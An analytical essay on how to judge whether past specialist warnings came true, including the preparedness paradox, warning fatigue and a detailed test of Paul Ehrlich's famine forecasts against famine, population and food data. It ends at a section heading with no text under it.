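# Did specialist communities that warned of past technological dangers turn out to be right?

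## What a specialist warning is and what it means for one to be right

Several times since the Second World War, scientists and engineers have warned the public that a technology or trend they study would do great harm. Governments answered some of these warnings with treaties, research bans or expensive repairs, and ignored others. People who doubt a new warning often cite the old ones as failures, while people who believe it cite many of the same ones as successes. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using the words "warning", "experts" and "right" loosely.

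A warning is a public claim that a stated activity will or may cause serious harm unless somebody acts. A conditional warning has the form "if this happens, or if nobody acts, that harm will follow". A specialist community is the people who work on a subject professionally and judge one another's work, for instance by refereeing papers or repeating experiments. Neither the press nor a single prominent author is a specialist community, even when the author belongs to one.

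Five well-known cases cover most of the difficulties.

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in his book *The Population Bomb* that the world was adding people faster than it could grow food for them. He expected hundreds of millions to starve to death over the following decade. (Population growth is a trend and not, strictly, a technology, but it turns up on such lists all the same. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, has it among the past panics.)

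In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing genes from one organism into another, often a common gut bacterium. Some of them feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

The Year 2000 problem arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Software engineers feared that date calculations would then go wrong in banks, power stations and government offices all at once.

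In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so they feared that more ultraviolet would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

In 1983 a group of atmospheric scientists including Carl Sagan argued that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the continents. They called this effect nuclear winter and feared that harvests would fail even in countries far from the fighting.

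### Writing the warning down first

Anyone judging such a warning should record, before looking at what happened, who gave it, what mechanism they described, how large a harm they expected, by when, and on what condition. If this is left until afterwards, both sides may quote the warning accurately, but sympathisers remember the part that came true and critics remember the part that failed.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 case histories. Its editors asked experts on each hazard to date the early warnings and trace how people used or ignored them. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. The editors chose 1974 for CFCs, though they allowed that someone might argue earlier clues were missed. According to slides from CHE (2013), a health and environment network, the case writers for the second volume also had to say where the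 knowledge came from and what arguments people made from it. Neither set of questions covers how much harm specialists predicted or by when. This omission matters little for asbestos, because nobody now doubts the harm, but those details matter most in cases where people still dispute whether the danger was real.

The five warnings differ widely in what they specify. Ehrlich gave a number and a decade. The engineers who warned about the year 2000 knew the date to the second but didn't agree on the size of the harm, and their predictions ranged from billing errors to general breakdown. The biologists who warned about gene splicing named possible harms but gave no number or date. Molina and Rowland's warning depended on industry continuing to release CFCs, and the nuclear winter warning depends on a war that has not taken place. Each gap in the record rules out one way of checking the warning,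 so no single test works for all five.

### Four judgements in place of one

An assessor can use the record to judge four things about a warning separately: whether the mechanism was real, whether the predicted size was right, whether the timing was right, and whether the response was worth its cost. The answers often differ within one case, so a single word such as "right" or "wrong" hides the differences.

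In the 1980s many people worried about the effect of acid rain on forests, lakes and health. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from human sources turn into acids in the air and come down in rain, snow or fog. Some American critics later called the worry a false alarm and held that acid rain posed little or no threat, while Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* classes it among the "real risks". Both sides could cite the same official finding. In 1996 the federal research programme on acid rain reported no known harm to most forest ecosystems, but it did report harm to certain very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, and added that the damage might spread if the pollution did not fall. The mechanism was real, but the proven damage to forests was limited. Neither verdict refutes the other,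 because the critics were judging the size of the harm and Hansen and Tickner were judging whether the mechanism was real.

"False alarm" is also an ambiguous label. Hansen and Tickner reviewed published examples and found that it had been applied to dangers on which the evidence was still unsettled, alarms that had never led to any regulation, products that the critic had cleared of one harm while overlooking another, and remedies that carried their own dangers. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of their review used questionable criteria and described many highly uncertain risks as "real". The objection has force, since "real" also reduces the evidence to a single label.

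The current dispute over Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, shows that one-word verdicts such as "right" or "wrong" settle little. In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a "visionary" and put the phrase "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, replied that the mass starvation never came. Much of her anger is about the coercive sterilisation he had urged on India, which belongs under the fourth part of the verdict and would be just as objectionable if the famine had arrived. Ehrlich and his wife Anne agreed with her that the timing was wrong. In a 2009 look back at *The Population Bomb*, they conceded that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", but maintained that the book dealt with problems people in 1968 should have been thinking about.

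Whether a forecast came true is a separate question from whether the warning was justified by what people knew when they gave it. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, and one of them died. According to Hansen and Tickner, a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, and new strains typically appeared at low levels late in one season and returned in force the next. The government's vaccine advisers recommended immunising the whole country, President Ford committed $135 million, and about 40 million Americans had the injection, but the epidemic never came.

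That warning failed as a forecast, but it was a fairly good reading of the evidence available in March 1976. The 1968 pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic had killed 70,000 and cost about $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent even the smaller financial loss, spending $135 million on it was reasonable as long as the chance of a pandemic was above roughly one in thirty, even without valuing lives beyond their economic cost. This calculation leaves out the side effects of the vaccination campaign, which killed some people. It also doesn't show that vaccinating everyone at once was the best plan. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal appeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea in open session. An assessor could reasonably find the warning justified but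 not the response.

A guess with no mechanism behind it can also come true. A specialist who puts the chance of harm at one in ten should expect no harm most of the time, so one year without harm is weak evidence about her judgement. We need many cases to score such warnings fairly, and therefore a base rate, which is the share of warnings of a given kind that proved true. Harm may also be avoided because people heeded the warning, a difficulty known as the preparedness paradox.

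### Was there a specialist community at all? Global cooling in the 1970s

All of this assumes that specialists gave the warning, but sometimes only a few of them did, or none. The best-studied example is the claim that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. Opponents of climate policy have used this claim for decades because, if true, it would mean the field reversed itself within a few years. In a 2003 US Senate speech, James Inhofe drew much of his evidence from 1970s news coverage, especially a 1975 *Newsweek* story, "The cooling world".

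Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, checked the claim of a cooling consensus against the journals. Two of the three worked at climate and polar research institutions, and the third was a newspaper journalist. They first stated that a consensus would have produced many articles projecting cooling and none projecting warming. Then they searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and JSTOR for 1965 to 1979, using terms such as "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling", and followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject. They kept papers that dealt with climate change, or with something that drives it, over decades to a century. They excluded conference proceedings, apart from a few prestigious reports, and causes that nobody clearly expected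 to grow, such as volcanic eruptions. They counted a paper as neutral if it projected no change, weighed warming against cooling influences without deciding which would prevail, or concluded that not enough was yet known. They also counted citations up to 1983 to see which papers other scientists had noticed.

| Direction | Papers 1965–1974 | Papers 1975–1979 | All papers | Citations to 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
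| Cooling | 5 | 2 | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 13 | 31 | 44 | 2,043 |

Cooling papers made up about a tenth of the total and received 12% of the citations. One weakness of the count is that most of the papers gave no temperature forecast for any particular year. The team counted a paper that calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide as a warming paper, and one that calculated the cooling effect of dust and smoke as a cooling paper, reasoning that both kinds of pollution were increasing. The team also traced references by hand, so nobody can reproduce the list exactly by repeating the searches. Even allowing for these weaknesses, seven cooling papers fall far short of a consensus. The dates qualify the result a little, since 31 of the 44 warming papers appeared in 1975 or later. Judging by the journals, the field at the end of 1974 was small and unsettled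 but leaned towards warming.

Journalists had some scientific basis for the cooling story. Thermometer records showed that average temperature had fallen since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. In 1972 the climatologist George Kukla and the geologist Robley Matthews wrote to President Nixon about the dangers of a colder climate, and by February 1973 the State Department had set up a panel on the question. In the most cited of the seven cooling papers, published in 1971, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider wrote that if the amount of fine particles in the air rose fourfold, the cooling could be enough to trigger an ice age. Such particles do cool the planet, but later work showed that the two men had overestimated this effect and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. These specialists did give a warning, but most of their colleagues who published on the subject did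 not share it.

People tend to leave out conditions and dates when they repeat such claims. In 2003 the former energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a statement from a 1972 National Science Board report that the present warm period should be drawing to an end. Peterson and colleagues point out that he omitted the words placing the next glacial age "some 20,000 years from now", as well as the next sentence, in which the board allowed that human interference might already have put the climate on a different path.

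Besides counting papers, an assessor can look for a community by reading the formal reviews of the period. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney, working for the US National Research Council, estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and its report does not mention a threat of cooling. Another way is to ask the scientists directly, as the National Defense University did in the late 1970s with a panel of about two dozen climatologists. Peterson and colleagues cite that survey as evidence of a collective lean towards slight warming. Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione (1992), in *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change*, are warier of it, because its conclusion came from averaging the answers of several members who predicted cooling with those of colleagues who predicted warming. Averaging opposed predictions can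 give a moderate result that hardly anyone on either side believes.

The wording of a survey also matters. Stewart and colleagues compare two surveys from around 1990 that asked scientists whether the world had warmed over the past hundred years. In the survey that allowed only "yes" or "no", 81% answered yes. In the other, which used a different sample and allowed "don't know", 60% did. For a period long past, a count of papers has the advantage that scientists wrote them before anyone knew the outcome and not in response to a survey question.

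The cooling episode shows the mistake of scoring a field by what the press, or one author, said. *Newsweek*'s writer quoted four scientists by name, none of whom offered a projection of future climate. The *New York Times* ran one headline in 1975 about a possible major cooling and another about a warming trend, both on stories by the same reporter. A single author is no safer a guide. When Stewart and colleagues asked 118 scientists whose opinion on the rate of warming they would most respect, the scientists named 119 different people, none more than 15 times.

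The CSIS commentary begins its list of failed panics with a 1964 article about an age of famine in the *New Republic*, a political magazine. Ehrlich is a harder case because he was a respected scientist, although he studied butterflies and his forecast was about harvests. That leaves open whether the agronomists and demographers of 1968 agreed with him, and the three million copies his book sold are not evidence either way.

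## What can be learned when the disaster does not happen

If a specialist community warns of a danger, people act on the warning and the harm never comes, the absence of harm alone doesn't show whether the action worked or there was never much to prevent. Governments cut the pollution that caused acid rain and the ozone hole. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that hardly anyone talks about either problem any more and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about, without mentioning those cuts.

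The preparedness paradox is that successful mitigation, meaning action to prevent or reduce harm, makes the danger look as if it had never been serious. In 1949 General Omar Bradley used the phrase for a different problem, that the United States needed costly military forces to be safe but could bankrupt itself paying for them. The current sense became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions kept deaths below early projections and some people concluded that the restrictions had been unnecessary.

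The paradox combines two claims. The first is that people who see little harm conclude that there was little danger, and the second is that a quiet outcome after strong mitigation reveals very little about the danger either way. Neither claim shows that a particular danger was real. Calling a quiet outcome an example of the paradox assumes that the danger was real and that the mitigation worked, which are usually the points in dispute.

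### Ideas that people confuse with it

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would gather in fewer hands while workers grew poorer. The forecast helped to spur union organising, which slowed the process. Such a forecast is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. The term describes a prediction's effect on events, whereas the preparedness paradox concerns what people conclude from those events, and either can occur alone. A city might strengthen its bridges during routine maintenance, without any public warning, and its citizens might still decide after the next earthquake that earthquakes are harmless. A conditional warning, that harm will follow unless people act, doesn't defeat itself, because it can still be true when people act and no harm follows.

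The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox in 1981. Most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them. For example, an older mother is more likely than a younger one to have a baby with Down syndrome, but younger mothers have most of the babies with the condition because they have more babies overall. A measure that helps a whole population may therefore do very little for each person who takes part, even if everyone judges the danger perfectly. During the pandemic, many people used Rose's term when they meant the preparedness paradox.

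In the levee effect, a levee keeps a river out for years, so people come to think the land behind it is safe and build houses on it. When a flood tops the levee, it destroys more than it would have before the houses were there. Because this false sense of safety adds to the danger, the size of a later disaster is a poor measure of the danger the levee builders originally faced.

### How far a quiet outcome should change a belief

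Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the absence of a disaster should change someone's belief that the danger was real. Suppose an observer is 50% sure that a danger is real. She thinks that a real danger has a 90% chance of causing harm if nobody acts, and that an unreal one will cause none.

In a hypothetical set of 200 such warnings, 100 are about real dangers. If nobody acts, 90 of the real dangers cause harm and 10 cause none by luck. No harm follows the 100 false warnings either, so only 10 of the 110 harmless cases involve a real danger. When the observer sees no harm, her belief that the danger was real should therefore fall from 50% to about 9%.

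If people acted first and removed 95% of the risk, the chance that a real danger does harm would drop from 90% to 4.5%. On average, 95.5 of the 100 real dangers would then do no harm, and neither would the 100 unreal ones, so her belief should fall only to about 49%. If the mitigation removed just 20% of the risk, the chance of harm would still be 72%, and seeing no harm should lower her belief to about 22%.

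| Mitigation | Real dangers that stay quiet, per 100 | Belief that the danger is real, after quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9% |
| Removes 20% of the risk | 28 | 22% |
| Removes 95% of the risk | 95.5 | 49% |

Let *p* be the starting belief that the danger is real, *h* the chance of harm if it is real and nobody acts, and *m* the share of that risk that mitigation removes. If the danger is real, the probability that no harm occurs is *q* = 1 − *h*(1 − *m*). If no harm occurs, the updated belief is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). In this example an unreal danger never causes harm, so *q* is also the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing no harm if the danger is real divided by the probability if it is not. When *q* is close to 1, the absence of harm should barely change anyone's belief.

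An assessor should therefore look hardest at the places where people did least to prevent the disaster. If luck in one place is independent of luck in another, one case in which no disaster followed weak mitigation provides as much information as about 28 such cases under strong mitigation. During the swine flu campaign of 1976, for example, roughly four in five Americans were not vaccinated, and a virus as contagious as the government's advisers feared should have spread among them. It did not, which is fairly strong evidence that this strain was never going to cause a pandemic, even without the vaccinations.

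Real cases are harder than the example for two reasons. First, people who do little to prepare may have been in less danger to begin with, and may have known it, so their escape is weaker evidence than it looks. Second, the assessor has to estimate *m*. If she thinks it equally likely that the mitigation removed 95% of the risk or only 20%, the absence of a disaster should bring her belief that the danger was real to about 38%. Two people who agree on everything else can still reach very different conclusions if one thinks the preparations were thorough and the other thinks they were mostly for show.

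### The opposite mistake

Believers in a warning can make an equally bad mistake by crediting every quiet outcome to the preparations. If they assume that the mitigation removed all the risk, *q* equals 1 and a quiet outcome does not change their belief. If harm had occurred, they would have said that the preparations were not good enough. Because they would accept no outcome as evidence against the warning, they can't use the outcome as evidence for it.

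The absence of a disaster is no proof that the danger was real. In every row of the table, belief in the danger ends below 50%, because having no disaster is never more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Some people still treat the absence as proof that the preparations worked, and hence that the danger was real. I suspect this mistake is tempting because a similar claim is true.

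If an observer assumes the danger was real but is unsure whether the mitigation was strong or weak, the absence of a disaster should raise her confidence that it was strong from 50% to about 77%. People easily forget that this result depends on the assumption. To become more confident that the danger was real, she needs other evidence, such as faults found during the repairs.

The best way to avoid both mistakes is for the people giving the warning to estimate *m*, the share of the risk they expect the preparations to remove, before the predicted date. They can also state where they expect the preparations to fall short. Estimates made afterwards deserve less trust, especially when they come from people who spent the money, such as the managers of Year 2000 repairs.

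A common defence of warnings compares them to insurance. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie argues that a quiet outcome no more refutes a sound warning than a house that doesn't burn down refutes a fire insurance policy. The comparison is right about whether precautions were justified but less convincing about how likely the disaster was. Householders know roughly how often houses burn because thousands have burned. A new technology may have no such record, in which case a quiet outcome is some of the little evidence available.

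### Whether success makes checking impossible

Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher who studied the Year 2000 problem, told the online magazine Slate that if you succeed in avoiding a problem, "you then don't have the evidence that you've been successful". Many people hold this view, and it is correct about the bare outcome after strong mitigation. But the outcome is seldom the only evidence. Five other checks remain, though few cases allow all of them:

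- Where a warning named an amount and a date, an assessor can compare it with the record for that date.
- Where researchers can safely stage the feared event on a small scale, they can try to produce it by experiment.
- Where some people prepared and others did not, an assessor can compare how they fared.
- Where scientists understand the mechanism well, they can model the world without the mitigation.
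- Where the triggering event has never occurred, scientists can test single links in the chain from cause to harm.

Comparison can even yield a dollar estimate of the damage that preparation prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of disaster damage and federal spending for American counties. They compared each county with itself over time to see whether it suffered less damage after the government had spent more there on preparedness, such as flood control, over the previous two presidential election cycles. They adjusted for national changes from one election to the next and for earlier damage. When preparedness spending was 1% higher, damage was about 0.1% lower. Because damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending only $670 million over two cycles, each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single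 cycle. Counting damage prevented in later years, discounted for interest and wear, they estimated that each dollar was worth about $15.

The figure is rough. The statistical margin of error alone puts the return between about $2 and $13 per cycle. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next one might return less. Still, other researchers can check and dispute this estimate of averted harm.

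### How voters respond to prevention

Healy and Malhotra mainly asked whether voters responded to disaster spending. They compared the vote for the president's party in each county, in the five elections from 1988 to 2004, with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness over the preceding three years. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal budget fits these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

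Voters' failure to reward preparedness spending looks like an example of the preparedness paradox. One explanation Healy and Malhotra offer is that voters cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the spending, but their further tests weaken that explanation. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and gave no detectable reward for collective relief such as clearing debris, even though its results are visible. Perhaps voters reward spending when they receive the money themselves. The data can't settle which explanation is right, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

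Concern about a danger can also fade while the danger remains. In late 2006, a little over a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The polls asked slightly different questions, which may explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

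### Near misses

Psychologists have studied a simpler situation, in which luck rather than preparation prevents the harm. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. The study found that people who knew of earlier near misses were less likely than those who did not to take precautions such as buying flood insurance or leaving before a hurricane. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

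How people interpret a near miss seems to matter a good deal to the risks they take afterward. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a follow-up by the same three researchers, which found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then took more risks. When people saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect weakened or reversed. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

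They call the first group's lower estimate of the danger illegitimate, which is fair if people already know the odds. If a storm is known to have a 30% chance of striking, escaping it once does not change the odds for the next such storm. But people who are working out the odds from experience should lower their estimate somewhat after an escape, by the same arithmetic as before, and they go wrong when they lower it too far.

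Behaviour in real storms doesn't always match these experiments. In July 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached later that season. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied evacuation in both storms and found no sign that escaping Bertha had made people ignore the warning about Fran.

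### Warning fatigue

Dow and Cutter were looking for the "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to stop responding. The effect appears readily in the laboratory. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes experiments from the 1980s in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. Each cancellation reduced the volunteers' trust in the alarm. In a 2023 online experiment led by Katharina Hembach-Stunden, participants saw ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection against extreme seasons. Participants whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts, while those whose forecasts often missed real dangers spent more, even when the forecast was "safe".

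Tornado warnings allow a test outside the laboratory because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. After allowing for other factors, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false alarm rate. Yet the same people had little idea of the rate, and 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and the study compared at most 17 counties' false alarm rates, so one or two unusual counties could have produced much of the result.

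*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, did not find the effect. It matched four online surveys of about 4,160 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016 with five years of county records. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, but people who believed false alarms were common were more likely, not less, to protect themselves. False alarm rates differed less among participants than the study's size suggests. The average county rate was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived where every tornado warning in the period had been false.

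By contrast, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, whose work Lim and colleagues cite, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm rates, even after accounting for the storms' strength and the length of the warning. Death counts are more reliable than people's recollections of what they did, but they don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Together, the tornado studies make some warning fatigue likely, but they don't establish how much there is.

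People may also stop responding to warnings for reasons other than false alarms. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent to smartphones. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, tracked movement through 17 million mobile devices. People moved quickly to shelter after an alert, and the researchers estimated that this response prevented 35–45% of civilian casualties. But the response weakened as the war went on, most of all where people had lived longest under a state of emergency. The researchers found that neither learning which alerts to trust nor finding better ways to shelter explained the decline.

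## Checking a forecast that carried a date: population growth and famine

Warnings are easiest to check when they name an amount and a date, as two American books of the late 1960s did. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, forecast that famine would sweep the poor countries by 1975 and that the United States would have too little spare grain to save them all. They proposed triage, the army surgeon's practice of leaving the worst wounded to die, and listed India, Egypt and Haiti among the countries that food aid could not save. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* followed in May 1968. According to an encyclopaedia entry on the book, Ehrlich applauded the Paddocks' "courage and foresight".

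The 1968 edition of Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and the 1971 revision changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s". The revision's most easily tested prediction was that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s. Ehrlich called this "a mere handful" compared with the numbers who would be starving before the end of the century.

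### Counting the dead

Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) lists famines since the mid-nineteenth century, with low and high estimates of the deaths in each. The famine column below gives the sum of the midpoints of these estimates for each decade. Deaths from a famine that spanned two decades are divided between them according to the number of years in each. The population figures come from the United Nations, and the food figures, in kilocalories per person per day, come from its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

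| Decade | Famine deaths | World population at start | Food supply per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 16.6 million | 3.0 billion | 2,360 (1964–66) |
| 1970s | 3.4 million | 3.7 billion | 2,440 (1974–76) |
| 1980s | 1.3 million | 4.4 billion | 2,660 (1984–86) |
| 1990s | 1.5 million | 5.3 billion | 2,800 (1997–99) |

Ehrlich forecast at least 100 million deaths in the 1970s, about thirty times the number in the table. The high estimates for all famines in the 1970s and 1980s add up to only about 6.2 million deaths.

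About 16 million of the 1960s deaths in the first row come from the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Without it, the 1960s total is about 0.6 million, so famine deaths in the rest of the world rose in the 1970s. There was also a food crisis in the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union bought huge amounts of grain after a bad harvest in 1972, wheat prices roughly tripled, and people starved in Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. A sympathetic reader could say that the Paddocks predicted the right year.

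The forecast was wrong about the countries and the cause, though. Egypt had no famine. India had a severe drought in Maharashtra in 1972–73. Some demographers estimate that it caused 130,000 extra deaths, while others think the government prevented nearly all such deaths by hiring up to five million people on public works. The two deadliest famines of the decade were in Cambodia, under and just after the Khmer Rouge, and in Bangladesh, where Our World in Data reports no significant fall in food per person. Traders and households in Bangladesh bought up rice because they expected floods to ruin the harvest, and the poor could no longer afford it.

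The counts of these deaths are poor. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025), in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex*, describe a "remarkable lapse" in studies of famine mortality between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa, and suggest as a rule of thumb that data get worse as emergencies get more severe. But the death toll for the 1970s would reach Ehrlich's minimum only if the counts had missed more than nineteen of every twenty deaths.

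Ehrlich's better reply was to count deaths from hunger outside famines. Most people who die of hunger die this way, from ordinary diseases that a well-fed person would survive. In a letter to the *New York Times* that Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* reprints in part, he claimed that "conservatively 200 million people" had starved since 1968, and cited an FAO estimate that hunger and malnutrition killed more than five million children a year. If these deaths are counted, hundreds of millions of people did die of hunger.

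But this defence turns the forecast into a description of the world as it already was. The 1971 edition cites an estimate that 10 to 20 million people would starve in the current year. If chronic hunger counts, ten million deaths a year was already the low end of that estimate, and the book did not warn of anything new.

Ehrlich also wrote in the book that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", a prediction that can be tested without deciding what counts as starvation. In a population of 4.4 billion, ten million additional deaths a year would raise the rate by about 2.3 per thousand, which demographers could hardly have missed. According to the entry on *The Population Bomb*, the rate fell from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90. A younger population can explain part of such a fall, but life expectancy also rose, from about 56 years in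 1970 to about 64 in 1990. The FAO estimates that more than a third of people in developing countries were chronically undernourished around 1970, and under a fifth by the late 1990s.

Famine deaths also fell over the longer term. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, great famines (those that kill at least 100,000 people) caused about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. New famines became only a little less frequent, falling from about five a decade to about four, but they killed far fewer people. The decline may not last, since Our World in Data (2025) estimates that famines killed over a million people in 2020–2023 alone.

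### The headcount was right

Ehrlich forecast that the population would grow and that the food supply could not keep up. Professional demographers predicted the population growth very well. In 1963, the United Nations' central projection for world population in 2000 was 6.13 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.15 billion. Its 1968 projection of 6.49 billion was less accurate but still within 6%. Nico Keilman, a demographer at the University of Oslo who evaluated the UN's projections from the 1950s to the 1990s, found much larger errors for particular regions and age groups. Some of these errors cancelled out in the world total, so its accuracy was partly due to luck.

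Ehrlich showed readers what the growth rate of the day, about 2% a year, would lead to if it continued. He made no projections of his own. At that rate a population doubles in 35 years, so the 3.7 billion people of 1970 would have become 7.4 billion by 2005. The world reached that number in about 2015. The method worked fairly well for large countries over a few decades, and EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that the growth rates of the period correctly implied that China would have more than a billion people by 2000.

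Projecting past growth forward worked less well where birth rates were about to fall. Ehrlich warned that Costa Rica would have twice as many people to feed in 1983 as in 1966 if the trend continued, but its population grew by roughly 60%. He also wrote that there was "no sign" of poor countries going through the demographic transition, the shift from large to small families that had already happened in rich countries. Birth rates in Taiwan and South Korea were falling as he wrote, and the world's growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, almost exactly when his book came out.

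The population grew roughly as forecast, but the predicted famine did not happen. This makes the forecast an unusually clear test of the link between the two. If population growth at 1960s rates had been enough to cause mass starvation, it should have done so in the 1970s and 1980s.

De Waal and colleagues go further and say that population growth "is not a factor in generating famine". A list of famines cannot support a claim that strong, and they themselves advise readers to draw only general conclusions from theirs. Our World in Data's comparison of countries found that those with more hunger tend to have faster-growing populations, but also that hunger fell fastest in the countries that grew fastest. The comparison leaves out the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and Somalia, which lacked data and have had both rapid growth and severe hunger. The evidence does support the view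 that war and government policy have determined where people starve in large numbers and that, contrary to what Ehrlich said, a growing population does not make famine unavoidable.

### What the specialists thought

The specialists on Ehrlich's subject were demographers, agronomists and agricultural economists, and they disagreed with one another.

Most specialists were worried. In May 1967 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, published a three-volume report called *The World Food Problem*. The panel concluded that solving the problem would take a long and massive effort "unprecedented in human history". It thought food supply was the critical matter for the immediate future, and that family planning had to begin at once because of what would happen after about 1985. The warning was conditional, since the panel told the government what to do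 and expected those measures to help.

Some specialists did agree with the Paddocks. One of the brothers was an agronomist. The plant biologist James Bonner, reviewing their book in *Science*, wrote that all serious students of the question thought famine in the poor countries was inevitable, so anyone who read only his review would have believed there was a consensus.

Specialists did not agree that population growth would lead to famine. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed the usual argument by treating population growth as one of the causes of a larger food supply. She held that farmers with plenty of land let most of it lie fallow, and that when their numbers grow they shorten the fallow, work harder and adopt new tools and methods. The American economist Theodore Schultz had argued in 1964 that poor farmers used what they had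 efficiently and would grow much more if given better seed and a reason to invest. Neither promised a good outcome, and Boserup's process can be slow and painful for those living through it, but both gave reasons to doubt that the food supply would stay on its old path. The demographer Donald Bogue of the University of Chicago was too optimistic in his 1967 article "The End of the Population Explosion". He expected growth to have nearly stopped by 2000, when it was still above 1% a year.

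The best evidence of disagreement is in Ehrlich's own book, *The Population Bomb*. He complained of "professional optimists" who greeted each fall in birth rates as the end of the population explosion. He also reported that after the good harvests of 1967 some agricultural experts, especially in the US Department of Agriculture, had moved from pessimism to "limited optimism", and he told readers not to listen to them.

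Ehrlich's evidence was also weaker than his tone suggested. He relied most on the harvest failures of 1965 and 1966, which left the world with 2% less food per person in 1966. Drought in India caused much of the alarm, and the United States shipped India nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop. By Ehrlich's own account, food per person had almost returned to its 1964 level a year later. When production stalled again in 1969, he attributed much of the stall to rich countries cutting back because they could not sell their surplus. Unsold grain in one place and hunger in another suggest that hungry people lacked the money to buy food, which is a different problem from the world running out of it.

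Many specialists shared Ehrlich's broad worry about population and food, but not his claim that famine on a vast scale was certain and close.

### Whether the famine was averted

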